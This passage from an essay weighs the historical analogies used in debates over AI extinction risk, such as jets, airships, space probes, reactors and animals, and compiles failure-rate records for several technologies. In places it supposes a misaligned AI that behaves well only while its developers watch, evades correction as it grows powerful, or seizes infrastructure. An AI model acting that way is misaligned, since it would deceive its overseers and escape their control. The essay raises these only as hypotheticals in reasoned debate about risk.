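The trouble is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed a filter. The objection has five steps:

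1. Fire, writing, printing, trains and computers are all still in use, partly because people found them safe enough to keep.
2. When a warning about a technology proves right, people tend to give the technology up, and it drops out of the list of familiar things.
3. A list of familiar technologies will therefore contain many false alarms even if most warnings were correct.
4. So the list supports only a narrower claim, that people exaggerated the dangers of technologies that turned out to be safe.
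5. That claim applies to AI only if AI will turn out to be safe, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

The comparison with jets and cars omits an obvious case, the passenger airship. In October 1930, the same year as LeCun's example, the British airship R101 crashed in France on its way to India, killing 48 of the 54 people aboard. The *Hindenburg* burned in New Jersey in 1937, and airlines soon stopped carrying passengers in hydrogen airships. Airships never appear in lists of foolish fears because anyone who warned against them in 1930 was right.

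Looking only at technologies still in use can make past warnings seem much less reliable than they were. Suppose that 100 technologies attracted warnings, and that the warnings were right about 80 of them. People later gave up 90% of the 80 dangerous technologies, leaving 8, and 10% of the 20 safe ones, leaving 18. Someone who looks only at the 26 still in use will find that 18 of the warnings, or 69%, were false alarms, even though 80% of all the warnings were correct.

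Another selection effect shaped LeCun's evidence. In the debate he recommended a website that collects old newspaper clippings of mistaken and sometimes absurd predictions about technology. People who compile such collections choose predictions that turned out to be wrong. A fair test would start with the warnings, for example by listing every technology that newspapers called dangerous in 1930, and then check what became of each one.

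Some warnings also look exaggerated because people acted on them. If a warning about a car leads to better brakes, the car causes fewer deaths than the critics predicted, and later readers may think the critics were alarmists. The argument from false alarms therefore fails as Andreessen and LeCun stated it, although their examples do show that widespread fear alone is poor evidence of danger.

This objection does not refute the turbojet argument if LeCun uses jets only to show that engineers can make a hazardous machine safe without knowing beforehand how. If he means that they usually succeed, he has to count the abandoned technologies too. Airships would count against him, and hydrogen was not their only danger. The United States Navy filled its airship *Akron* with helium, which does not burn, but 73 people died when it crashed in a storm in 1933.

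He would also have to decide what counts as one technology. Jet airliners became safe, but airlines never went back to flying the original Comet. The jet airliner is one success if he counts kinds of machine, but counting designs adds at least one failure.

### Regulation and markets as the filter

A defender of LeCun can welcome the airship as a precedent. Airlines stopped using hydrogen airships because passengers could see that they were dangerous and could fly in aeroplanes instead. On this view, customers, courts and governments remove dangerous technologies from the market, and they would do the same with dangerous AI. The defender then has to claim only that people either fix a dangerous machine or stop using it, not that engineers always succeed.

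American aviation in the 1920s is good evidence for this reply. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* recounts that barnstormers, pilots who toured the country giving flying shows, had 179 accidents in 1923, killing 85 people. The barnstormers resisted federal licensing, but aircraft manufacturers wanted safety standards because people who associated flying with death would not buy tickets. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926 at the manufacturers' urging, and the act became the basis of American aviation regulation.

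*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) credits increasingly strict rules and international protocols with helping to make aviation more than 1,000 times safer. Better engines, radar and weather forecasts also helped, and the overall figure doesn't separate their effects from those of the rules. Still, LeCun's "careful engineering" took place in an industry whose regulators could ground aircraft. In Paris he rejected rules meant to hold back AI research. He could consistently want regulators to check products but leave research alone, but then the aviation precedent supports him only if someone checks the products.

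Car makers were much less cooperative. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, about the dangers of American cars. *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026) describes how General Motors hired private detectives to follow Nader, ask his acquaintances about his sex life and politics, and arrange for women to try to entrap him. The company's president had to apologise before the Senate, and in 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act. The filter worked, but only after Americans had been driving mass-produced cars for more than half a century, and against the resistance of a company that knew its product well.

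Aircraft makers and car makers had different reasons to care about safety. When an airliner crashes, the public learns who made it, and some people may decide not to fly. Car crashes kill a few people at a time, and manufacturers could blame the drivers. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, reports that they make a similar distinction. They argue that markets can reward safety in aviation and self-driving cars because it is clear who caused the harm and who is liable, but that markets do less to reward it in social media, where responsibility is unclear.

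Some AI failures would resemble plane crashes in this respect. If a company's AI agent wiped a hospital's records, the hospital would know whom to sue. But a misaligned AI that behaved well whenever its developers were watching would give customers and regulators nothing to react to, and after an unrecoverable failure no one could sue or legislate. Regulators can sometimes act before a disaster, as they now do when they certify a new airliner before it carries passengers, but their standards draw heavily on what investigators learned from earlier crashes.

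### The cost in lives

LeCun's comparison is consistent with the thousands of passenger deaths that TIME's editors noted, but those deaths change what it implies about AI. If AI develops as jets did, some early systems will fail badly, and later systems will become safe partly through those failures. Engineers call this reliability growth, the fall in a system's failure rate as people find faults in use and remove them.

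A rough calculation shows how the safety of learning from accidents depends on the chance that each one is irrecoverable. Suppose each serious accident leads engineers to remove a tenth of the remaining risk. Making the technology 1,000 times safer then takes 66 accidents. Aviation could learn from repeated accidents because even its deadliest, the collision of two jumbo jets on Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people and left others able to learn from it. If each accident instead had a 0.1% chance of being irrecoverable, the chance of recovering from all 66 would be about 94%. At 1% per accident, it would be about half, and at 5%, about 3%.

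LeCun could fairly answer that engineers also learn from failures that hurt nobody, such as an engine that blows up on a test stand. If nine in ten lessons came from harmless failures, engineers would need only about seven serious accidents, and even if each carried a 5% risk, the chance of getting through them all would be about 70%. For AI, the harmless failures would have to come from systems too weak to do lasting damage, and those systems would need to have the same faults that make stronger ones dangerous.

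## The charge that comparisons are picked to fit a conclusion

Each side accuses the other of picking comparisons to fit its conclusion, and anyone who has already decided what to prove about AI can usually find a machine that supports it. LeCun cited jets but not airships. Yudkowsky cited Viking 1, which NASA lost contact with because of a bad software update. He left out Voyager 1, which had a memory chip fail and which NASA engineers repaired by software in 2024 from more than 20 billion kilometres away.

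Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who later co-founded the start-up Mechanize, made this charge in 2024, using an example from a podcast. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, had compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but tear its keeper's face off when grown. Barnett asked why Cotra had picked a chimpanzee when, in his view, a golden retriever would have done equally well. He suspected that the dog would have undermined the point. He accepted that the chimpanzee comparison shows that a badly aligned AI is possible, but saw no reason to consider it a better guide to what is likely.

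Golden retrievers are gentle largely because people bred from gentle dogs for many generations. Nobody has done that with chimpanzees, so a chimpanzee raised in a house is still a wild animal. Which animal is the better comparison depends on whether training shapes an AI's motives, as breeding shaped those of dogs, or only teaches it to behave well, as with a chimpanzee raised in a house. Choosing between them therefore requires evidence about AI training, not more facts about animals.

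One reader defended Cotra by pointing out that the podcast's host had also mentioned a rival comparison, with Google Maps. Barnett replied that this was a weak rival, because hardly any well-informed optimist thinks of AI as like Google Maps. Another reader turned the charge on Barnett, who had described AIs growing up inside human society and called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. The reader thought Barnett was still reasoning by analogy, with the steps hidden.

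### Testing both camps

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accused Yudkowsky and Soares of picking the comparisons in their book to fit its conclusion. All three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in the dispute. They complained that the chapter arguing for misalignment spends roughly 800 words on a conversation between two aliens and over 1,400 on an imaginary AI company, and cites almost no research on real systems.

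A simple way to test the charge is to look for another case that resembles AI about as closely but turned out the other way. If one is easy to find, the original comparison shows little more than that its outcome is possible.

Soares's example of sugar and fat draws on a comparison between AI training and evolution, which he and Yudkowsky rely on heavily. They expect training to shape an AI's motives as unpredictably as natural selection shaped human tastes. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, instead adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think a person's upbringing is a closer comparison, because a child raised in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to agree.

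The point about the genome is good, and it would be just as good if it led to a gloomier conclusion. But moneylending is a poor example. The medieval Church condemned interest, and Italian bankers raised in that faith hid it in the exchange rates on bills payable in another city. Some of them feared for their souls and left money to the Church, but they still collected the interest. An AI that absorbed a rule and then found a way around it would be much like the one Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

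Barnett and colleagues' comparisons are open to the same charge. They cite cars, planes and electricity as technologies that became safer through successive versions. Asbestos and leaded petrol did not, and people kept using both for decades after doctors had linked them to illness. Barnett and colleagues also say that Microsoft is strong enough to resist control in some ways but too weak to take over the world, and that AIs will pass through a similar stage in which people can correct them. The East India Company passed through that stage too. In 1690 the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb, who had just beaten the company in a war, fined it and let it resume trading, but by 1765 it was collecting the taxes of Bengal.

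They also compare a friendly AI to a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. Many motives could explain the cookies, including a plot to poison everyone, but nobody suspects a plot without specific evidence. But people trust the colleague partly because they know of many colleagues and very few poisoners. Anyone who extends the same trust to a superintelligence is assuming that a base rate drawn from humans applies to it too.

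The plainest double standard in the essay is its treatment of imaginary examples. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that slow progress would not help, because a captive dragon will roast its owner once it matures, however long that takes. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether their rate of growth would matter. But a few paragraphs earlier they had argued from imaginary people, genetically engineered over many generations until they could defeat everyone else.

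Lists of precedents raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. A list of harmless inventions suffers from survivorship bias, and a list of famous disasters has roughly the opposite fault because it includes only technologies that failed spectacularly. Few people have heard of Mars Global Surveyor, which NASA launched in 1996 with copies of several instruments lost with Mars Observer. It orbited Mars for nine years before a mistake in commands from Earth led to its loss.

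Leaving out successes does little to weaken Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, because it uses its disasters mainly as illustrations. The argument he and Soares make from evolution is more open to the criticism. A single case in which selection produced unexpected motives is weak support for their near-certainty that current methods would produce a misaligned superintelligence.

### Reference-class tennis

Yudkowsky calls this kind of dispute reference-class tennis, in which each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own and neither can say which is right. In 2010 he discussed two very different classes that people had proposed for AI that improves itself. A LessWrong user had put it among beliefs in the coming of a new world, all of which had supposedly proved false. The economist Robin Hanson had put it among the great accelerations in economic growth, such as the invention of farming,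 and calculated that the economy would next double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human designers, because anyone who expected things to carry on as before would have been badly wrong both times. He disliked the game because, whatever happened, someone could say afterwards that AI had belonged to the matching class all along.

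The term came up again in 2012, in an argument with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI might be a tool like Google Maps, which proposes a route but does not drive the car. When readers defended Karnofsky, Yudkowsky listed three marks of reference-class tennis:

1. Many classes are available, and each player has a different favourite.
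2. The new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another.
3. The player cites the class in a way that is meant to end the argument.

One of Karnofsky's defenders complained that a person who fits this description is wrong by definition, which makes the term more an insult than a diagnosis. But the part of the description about differences is a useful test. Yudkowsky illustrated it with a student who plans to finish an essay eight days early. The student had planned to finish the last three about ten days early but finished them only one or two days early. The new essay differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other, so one day early is a sensible forecast, even if the student says this time is different.

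By that standard, neither probes nor jets provide an outside view of superintelligence. Viking 1 and Mars Observer had far more in common with each other than either has with an AI, and the same is true of any two airliners. Both camps are therefore drawing analogies, and the good record of forecasts from past cases does little to support their arguments.

Another of Karnofsky's defenders argued that Yudkowsky had also chosen a reference class for AI, namely things that people understand best by discussing the details and ignoring the record of anything similar. He said this let Yudkowsky gain an advantage in the argument while pretending not to use reference classes. Yudkowsky replied that, by that reasoning, atheism is a religion and bald is a hair colour.

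The joke does not settle the matter, because someone who refuses to choose a class and makes a confident forecast from the details is still trusting that kind of reasoning, which has its own track record. Kahneman's textbook team reasoned from the details and was wrong by years. An earlier commenter on LessWrong had proposed a class of this kind for predictions about superintelligence, made up of people thinking about matters far from everyday life, where nothing quickly corrects their mistakes. The commenter thought clever people had often said absurd things in those conditions, and did not exempt himself or Yudkowsky.

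A more recent critic makes a related complaint, that no observation can count against the premise that AI is different. If past technologies met bottlenecks, a believer can say that enough intelligence would get around them, and if today's AI seems harmless, that it isn't yet the kind that matters. One reader replied that some differences are obvious. The fact that electricity never automated all mental work is hardly a reason to think AI won't, because there is a clear way for AI to do so and there never was one for electricity. A claim of uniqueness is much easier to judge when, as here, it comes with a particular difference and an explanation of why it matters.

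### Replies to the charge

Cotra's defenders pointed out that the chimpanzee comparison was useful for showing that appearances can deceive, which Barnett had already conceded. An illustration of that point does not need a counterexample like the golden retriever, but listeners may take away more than the speaker claimed. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, which collects 55 ways of describing AI, reports a 2011 experiment in which researchers described crime to some people as a beast and to others as a virus. Those who read about a beast leaned more towards tougher law enforcement, and those who read about a virus gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. The metaphor influenced opinions, but most people in both groups still favoured enforcement.

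Another reply is that people may reject a comparison because it is bad, whatever its conclusion. Cotra rejected the comparison with Google Maps because programmers decided what it should do and wrote code to make it do that, whereas nobody writes an AI's behaviour that way. This is a proper reason because anyone can check it without first deciding whether AI is dangerous.

A proper reason for rejecting a comparison also has to apply to comparisons that its author likes. Cotra's objection counts against both space probes and jet engines, because their designers specified every part, so it weakens Yudkowsky's favourite precedents and LeCun's about equally. Someone who used it to reject jet engines but kept space probes would be open to Barnett's charge. The objection does not apply to the chimpanzee, since nobody designed that either.

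Freitas-Groff gives a different defence. Even if no one can say which class is right, some are more plausible than others, and comparing them shows which ones a forecaster must rely on to reach a high or low estimate of the risk. A forecaster who gives much weight to what humans have done to other species will be more worried than one who starts from asteroids and other known threats to humanity. The two can then argue about whether a superintelligence is more like a new species or an asteroid, which is better than arguing about whose estimate is right.

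This improves on exchanging single examples, but whoever compiles the collection still has to choose what goes into it. One of Freitas-Groff's classes consists of past inventions that seemed threatening, a definition he acknowledges is subjective. None of those inventions caused human extinction, so each further scare added to the list lowers the estimated risk from AI, and a compiler who wanted a low estimate could get one by adding more.

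### Whether AI extinction has a reference class

Barnett thinks people should choose their cases more fairly. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that human extinction from AI has no reference class, and if so, choosing fairly would not be enough. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* contrasts such an extinction with a catastrophic asteroid impact, which nobody alive has seen either. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI has no comparable rule connecting small failures with large ones. Freitas-Groff tried to extrapolate from recorded AI incidents to one that kills everybody, and called the fit tenuous and poor.

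If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, though, low estimates are no better founded than high ones. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the base rate of human extinction is zero and that any estimate of the threat from technology should therefore start from zero. But an event without a reference class has no base rate, not even zero. Starting from zero would also make the estimate impossible to raise, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the earlier odds by the strength of the new evidence, and the result would always be zero. A forecaster who started there would still put the risk at zero after watching an AI seize a country's power stations.

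Narayanan and Kapoor look for errors almost entirely in the high estimates. They mention in a footnote that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but find the reasons less persuasive and leave them aside. They say this is because people use high estimates to justify laws that restrict freedom, so the burden of proof falls on those who make the estimates. That is a reasonable view of what a government owes to the people it restricts, and it may be grounds for rejecting a law, but it is not evidence that the risk is small.

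Narayanan and Kapoor go further at the end of the essay, where they say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected, asking how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. We can know whether a measure raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is. For example, a smoke alarm reduces the risk of dying in a house fire even if nobody has calculated the chance of one. But knowing the direction requires an argument about causes, which Narayanan and Kapoor left for a later essay. And once they rely on arguments about causes, they can't dismiss Yudkowsky's merely because no reference class supports them.

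Barnett's charge could also be made against their opening example. They ask whether anyone would take seriously an unexplained forecast that aliens will probably land within ten years, and remark that governments don't worry much about alien invasion. The example does show that a number without reasons deserves little attention. But no one is trying to bring aliens here, while several companies are spending heavily to build superintelligence. A new virus in a laboratory would also be unlike anything seen before, but people would want to know what it did before they stopped worrying.

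Without a reference class, precedent therefore can't justify confident reassurance any more than confident alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that suit a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The same reader asked that the policies also do some good if the risk is high. That seems right, since people who refuse to quantify the risk have no grounds for ignoring the possibility that it is high.

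### Evidence of motivated selection

An experiment on mock judges suggests that even honest people with nothing to gain end up with comparisons that fit their conclusions, so a convenient comparison need not be a sign of bad faith. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) gave students an invented lawsuit about a message an investor had posted on the internet. The company suing him compared the internet to a newspaper, which can be sued for libel, and the investor compared it to a telephone system, which cannot.

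Before the students heard of the lawsuit, they rated both comparisons as mildly apt, and those who rated one higher tended slightly to rate the other higher too. Of the 48 students in the main analysis, 26 then found for the company and 22 for the investor, and three quarters were highly confident. By then, students who found for the company favoured the newspaper comparison and rejected the telephone one, while those who found for the investor did the reverse. The correlation between the two ratings had fallen from 0.28 to −0.65.

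Holyoak and Simon told half of these students to delay their verdict until they had heard from another judge, and asked for their ratings in the meantime. Most of the shift had already happened. This suggests that the ratings changed while the students were deciding, not just afterwards to justify the decision. The best predictor of the eventual verdict was what the students had said at the start about whether the law ought to regulate the internet. In a smaller experiment, students who sided with the investor later remembered their original opinions as more favourable to him than they had been, though the evidence for this was weaker.

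*Mechanism of Motivated Reasoning?* (2007) describes two experiments in which people read about a discrimination case and a precedent. They were more likely to find the precedent similar if its outcome suited their politics, especially when the two cases were moderately alike. Legal training did not seem to reduce the effect. A similar bias could easily affect the AI debate, where people often have views about regulation before they have any about engineering precedents such as reactors. Superintelligence is at best moderately similar to a space probe or an airliner, so this is the kind of comparison that people's preferences can distort most, and expertise may not prevent it.

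But training can also produce honest disagreement. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* argues that people perceive similarity through what they know, so those with different training will notice different similarities. It rejects the sceptical view that judges use analogies mainly to disguise decisions they have already made. A rocket engineer may notice that there is no second chance to launch an AI, and a machine learning researcher may notice that a network still works after losing a layer, without either of them trying to protect a conclusion.

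Testing this charge requires evidence about which comparisons people choose when their interests differ, and financial researchers have collected some. Analysts who recommend shares usually compare a company with a few similar ones, known as its peers, and highly valued peers make the company look cheap. *Analysts' choice of peer companies* (De Franco, Hope and Larocque, 2015) found that analysts tend to pick peers with high valuations, and that the tendency varies with their incentives and ability. The paper describes this as partial support for the idea that the choice is strategic, but notes that other explanations are hard to rule out. Hope said in a Rotman School of Management announcement that most analysts use reasonable criteria.

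Later work on the same set of choices supports him. Researchers writing for the CFA Institute (2024) paired each peer an analyst had chosen with a company of similar size and valuation in the same industry that the analyst had passed over. Judging by their financial statements, the chosen companies still tended to be more like the one under study. So the analysts seem to have both favoured flattering comparisons and cared about real similarity.

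None of these studies concerned AI, but researchers could use the same methods to study comparisons with AI. They could describe Viking 1 and Voyager 1 to engineers, stop each story just before the software update, and ask how closely the situation resembles the development of AI. They would then reveal what happened and ask again. If engineers who fear AI began to find Viking the closer match and those who don't began to find Voyager closer, that would be good evidence of motivated selection. If rocket engineers and machine learning researchers disagreed from the start and did not change their ratings, they would probably be disagreeing honestly about what AI is like.

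## What the records of rockets, aircraft, cars and reactors show

Space probes and airliners may be less different than they look. People who cite probes usually mean early or single attempts, while people who cite airliners mean today's airliners, which follow 70 years of crashes and corrections. If rockets also become reliable with practice, and the first jets were also dangerous, Yudkowsky and LeCun are describing two stages of the same process. If rockets stay unreliable however long engineers work on them, the precedents differ in kind, and a forecaster has to decide which kind AI belongs to.

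Published counts of failures can partly settle this. Each compiler defines failure differently, though, and the definitions sometimes matter more than the rates.

### Rockets and spacecraft

On 30 March 2025, a new German rocket called Spectrum fell into the sea off Norway about half a minute into its first flight. *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* (2025), an article by the launch-database company Seradata, gives the record of new orbital rockets since 2010. On first flights, 18 of 40 failed (45%), as did 7 of 26 on second flights, 1 of 18 on third flights and 2 of 13 on fourth flights. None of the 12 fifth flights failed.

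Partial failures count as failures here, so Ariane 6 is marked as having failed on its first flight, which Payload's *Q1 2025 Global Orbital Launch Attempts by Country* (2025) describes as a partial failure. Counting only total losses would give a lower failure rate.

Survivorship bias also makes the later flights look more reliable, because companies sometimes give up on a rocket that fails, as Relativity Space did with Terran 1 after its only flight. A fairer test is to follow the 12 rockets that flew at least five times. Four of them failed on the first flight (33%), but only three of their next 48 flights failed (6%). So most of the improvement is real, at least for rockets whose builders could afford to keep going.

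Experienced builders do much better with new rockets. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) covers the first two flights, from 1980 to 2017, of new American rockets whose developers already had at least five successful launches. Fifteen of the 151 flights, about 10%, ended in loss of the mission. Part of the gap between 10% and 45% arises because the paper also counts old rockets with a new engine or upper stage as new.

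As with the invented agency's files, a forecast of AI failure would start near 10% if we treat superintelligence as the next model from an experienced company, and near 45% if we treat it as the first machine of its kind.

Rockets have failed on their first flights about as often since 2010 as they did in the decades before 2006. A 2006 count in The Space Review covered the first orbital attempt of every rocket family up to then and found 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures. The Space Review also published a reasonable objection that the launches of the 1950s were a poor guide to modern rockets, because "we should have learned something since then". Engineers have learned a great deal about rockets since the 1950s, but new companies evidently can't acquire all of that knowledge by reading.

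Rockets as a whole have become fairly reliable because most launches use established designs. Slingshot Aerospace's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* lists eight failures among 259 orbital attempts in 2024, or 3%.

Cross and Vesely also estimate how far careful preparation can substitute for flights. For a hypothetical two-stage rocket, they put the chance of failure at about 1 in 7 on the first flight and 1 in 75 after ten flights without a failure. If the builder uses boosters and upper-stage engines already proven on other rockets, the first-flight figure drops from 13.4% to 9.0%. They give no such credit for the flight software, because it would be unique to the new rocket. They warn that the usual engineering risk models describe a mature rocket, and that an average first flight can be ten times as risky.

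Missions to Mars did not become reliable until after 2000. The United States and the Soviet Union launched 12 in the 1960s, and three succeeded. Of the seven launched in the 1990s, two succeeded. From 2001 to 2020, 14 of 15 succeeded, counting a mission as a success if its main spacecraft did its job, even if a small lander it carried was lost. NASA had run its Mars missions of the late 1990s on tight budgets, and after losing two of them in 1999 it spent more on testing and review. The improvement followed that change in effort more closely than it followed the number of earlier attempts.

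Small satellites failed more often in the later part of the period from 2000 to 2016. In *Small-Satellite Mission Failure Rates*, a study for NASA, Jacklin (2019) found that 28.6% of missions launched in the first nine years failed or partly failed, compared with 42.6% in the next eight. The share lost to rocket failures stayed at about 6.1%. Counting partial successes as successes lowers the later figure only to 38.2%. The definition of failure is strict. According to New Space Economy, a student satellite that reaches orbit but never transmits counts as a failure even if the students learned a lot from building it.

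The most likely explanation is that small satellites became cheap. Launches rose from about 15 a year to 48, many of the builders were new, and teams had less reason to test a satellite when they would lose little if it failed. A field's average failure rate can therefore rise even as the field gains experience, because failures among newcomers can outweigh improvement among experienced teams.

### Airliners and cars

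Early jets were far more dangerous than today's. Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety* cites Boeing data showing more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 0.09 per million flights. The rate has therefore fallen by a factor of nearly 400 since 1959, but few jets were flying that year, so a handful of crashes could change its rate a lot.

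Boeing's accident counts begin in 1959 and Airbus's in 1958, so both miss the worst period in the history of the jet airliner, including the Comet crashes of 1954. Both also leave out the June 2025 crash of Air India Flight 171, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified its cause. Including it would raise Airbus's 2025 figure from 0.09 to about 0.11. Airbus excludes sabotage, military action and test flights, and it counts an accident as fatal if someone was killed or seriously injured.

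New types of airliner, unlike new companies' rockets, seem to benefit from what engineers learned on earlier types. Airbus sorts jets into four generations, and its latest ten-year average rates of fatal accidents per million flights are 2.45 for the first generation, 1.11 for the second, 0.14 for the third and 0.04 for the fourth. Third-generation jets introduced electronic displays and terrain warnings, and crashes into terrain fell by 87% compared with the second generation. The fourth generation added computers that stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft, and accidents from loss of control fell by 91%. However, Airbus starts each generation's average only in its tenth year of service, so these figures are weak evidence of how safe a new type is when it first carries passengers.

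A new type can also bring new faults. The Boeing 737 had been in service for half a century when two airliners of its new MAX version crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

Many people died while the industry learned to make jet travel safer. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 645 fatal accidents in 998 million departures since 1959. They killed 30,434 people on board and 1,282 others. Only 31 of those accidents happened in the last ten years.

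Cars have killed many more people. In 1921 about 24 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled. The *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, from the federal road safety agency (NHTSA, 2026), gives a rate of 1.10 and a total of 36,640 deaths, up from about 13,000 in 1921. Driving became about twenty times safer per mile, but annual deaths nearly tripled because Americans drive so much more. The 1921 figures predate NHTSA's own records, which go back to 1975.

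Progress on the roads has also stalled. The fatality rate was 1.08 in 2014, slightly lower than it is now. It rose sharply during the pandemic and then fell. Deaths fell another 4.3% in the first quarter of 2026, to 7,770, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate*.

### Reactors

Severe reactor accidents are so rare that the estimated rate depends heavily on which events are counted. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) counts four core melts at power stations by the end of 2011: Dumfries in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The world's power reactors had by then run for 14,766 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), so the rate was about one melt in 3,700 reactor-years. Because there were only four events, the 95% confidence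 interval is wide, from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548.

Rose and Sweeting count the three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima as one accident because the same tsunami disabled all three reactors. Counting them separately would give one meltdown in about 2,500 reactor-years. *General Conclusions*, a book chapter, counts 11 meltdowns and gives a rate of one in 1,300. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, a page from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, counts only three significant accidents in more than 20,000 reactor-years, or one in about 6,700. People who agree about what happened at every site can therefore differ fivefold about the rate.

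The prototypes are the most important omission. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) lists accidents at seven experimental or demonstration reactors between 1952 and 1969, and calls it "improper and misleading" to count them with commercial ones. One was SL-1, a small American army reactor that exploded in 1961 and killed its three operators. Leaving these out makes sense for a government deciding whether to license a power station, but much less sense for someone who wants to know how first attempts turn out, because most of the early trouble happened at the prototypes.

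The evidence that reactor operators learned from experience depends on which accidents are on the list. Rose and Sweeting found no sign of learning in 16 incidents that *The Guardian* had collected. In a longer list of 99 accidents, the yearly chance of an accident at any given reactor fell from 1.0% in 1963 to 0.4% in 2010, a factor of 2.5, while total operating experience grew about 150 times. But 54 of the 99 accidents happened in the United States, far more than its share of reactors would suggest. Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American reactors had more accidents or the country was better at recording them.

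Other researchers describe nuclear safety as improving in steps. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* reports that the frequency of costly accidents fell sharply after Chernobyl and then stayed about the same. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) adds that accidents have become rarer but more severe, and estimates a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. Visualizing Energy reports that the frequency of reactor core damage in the United States fell fivefold between 1992 and 2005, but also cites an assessment that Fukushima raised the estimated near-term risk enough to offset 30 years of improvements.

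Engineers were too optimistic about reactors, as they were about new rockets. A large American study in 1975 estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, which lies outside Rose and Sweeting's confidence interval for the rate that followed worldwide. One reason is that a risk model covers only the chains of events that somebody thought of. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the models for American nuclear power stations missed 30% of the significant near-accidents between 2000 and 2010.

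### Early and late rates compared

The table gives the earliest and latest usable figures from each record. The rates in different rows measure different things, so it is best to compare figures only within a row.

| Record and definition of failure | Early rate | Later rate | Did the first full-scale attempt work? | What did the learning period cost? | Is the failure rate accepted now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
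| New orbital rockets since 2010; total or partial failure (Seradata) | 45% of first flights | 0 of 12 fifth flights; 3% of all launches in 2024 (Slingshot Aerospace) | Slightly more often than not | Mainly money and cargo | Yes for satellites, which owners can insure |
| Mars missions; main spacecraft did not do its job | 9 of 12 launched in the 1960s | 1 of 15 launched from 2001 to 2020 | No, the first success was the seventh launch | Money and years of work | Yes, for missions without a crew |
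| Small satellites; total or partial failure (Jacklin) | 28.6%, 2000–2008 | 42.6%, 2009–2016 | No separate figure | Little per satellite | Yes, because failure is cheap |
| Jet airliners; fatal accidents per million flights (Werfelman for 1959, Airbus for 2025) | More than 35 in 1959 | 0.09 in 2025 | Yes in testing, but the Comet failed in service | More than 31,000 lives | Yes |
| American roads; deaths per 100 million vehicle miles (NHTSA for 2025) | About 24 in 1921 | 1.10 in 2025 | Yes, at low speed | About 4 million lives | By drivers, but less so by regulators |
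| Power reactors; any recorded accident, per reactor-year (Rose and Sweeting) | 1.0% in 1963 | 0.4% in 2010 | Yes at power stations, but several prototypes suffered core damage | 30 early deaths at Chernobyl, disputed later ones, and hundreds of billions of dollars | Disputed |

Whether people accept a technology has little to do with how often it fails. A 3% chance of losing a satellite is a normal business risk, but few people would board an airliner with those odds. Americans keep driving, although the chief lawyer of the US road safety agency has called the number of deaths "far too high" (NHTSA, 2025). Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 while China is building many more, although both countries had much the same global safety record to consider.

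Established rockets are much safer than new ones, and the same is true of airliners, but their failure rates differ too much for them to be stages of one record. In 2024, after nearly 70 years of orbital launches, a rocket was still about 900 times more likely to fail than a jet was to have a fatal accident in 1959. The two definitions of failure differ, but not by enough to explain a gap that large.

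A defender of the idea could fairly answer that rockets have had far less practice. People have attempted only about 7,000 orbital launches, and airlines now make that many flights in two hours. Part of the reason is physical. A test pilot can taxi a new aircraft, take it up for half an hour and land if something feels wrong. A rocket has to go nearly all the way to orbit on its first flight, and until recently every flight destroyed it. Engineers therefore learn less from each attempt and can afford fewer attempts.

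These records don't fully support either camp. Experienced American developers lost only one rocket mission in ten, so new machines don't usually fail regardless of who builds them. The safety of airliners is also not evidence that enough refinement would make any machine as safe. The useful questions about AI are how gradually developers can test it and how much a new system inherits from earlier ones.

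### Reliability growth

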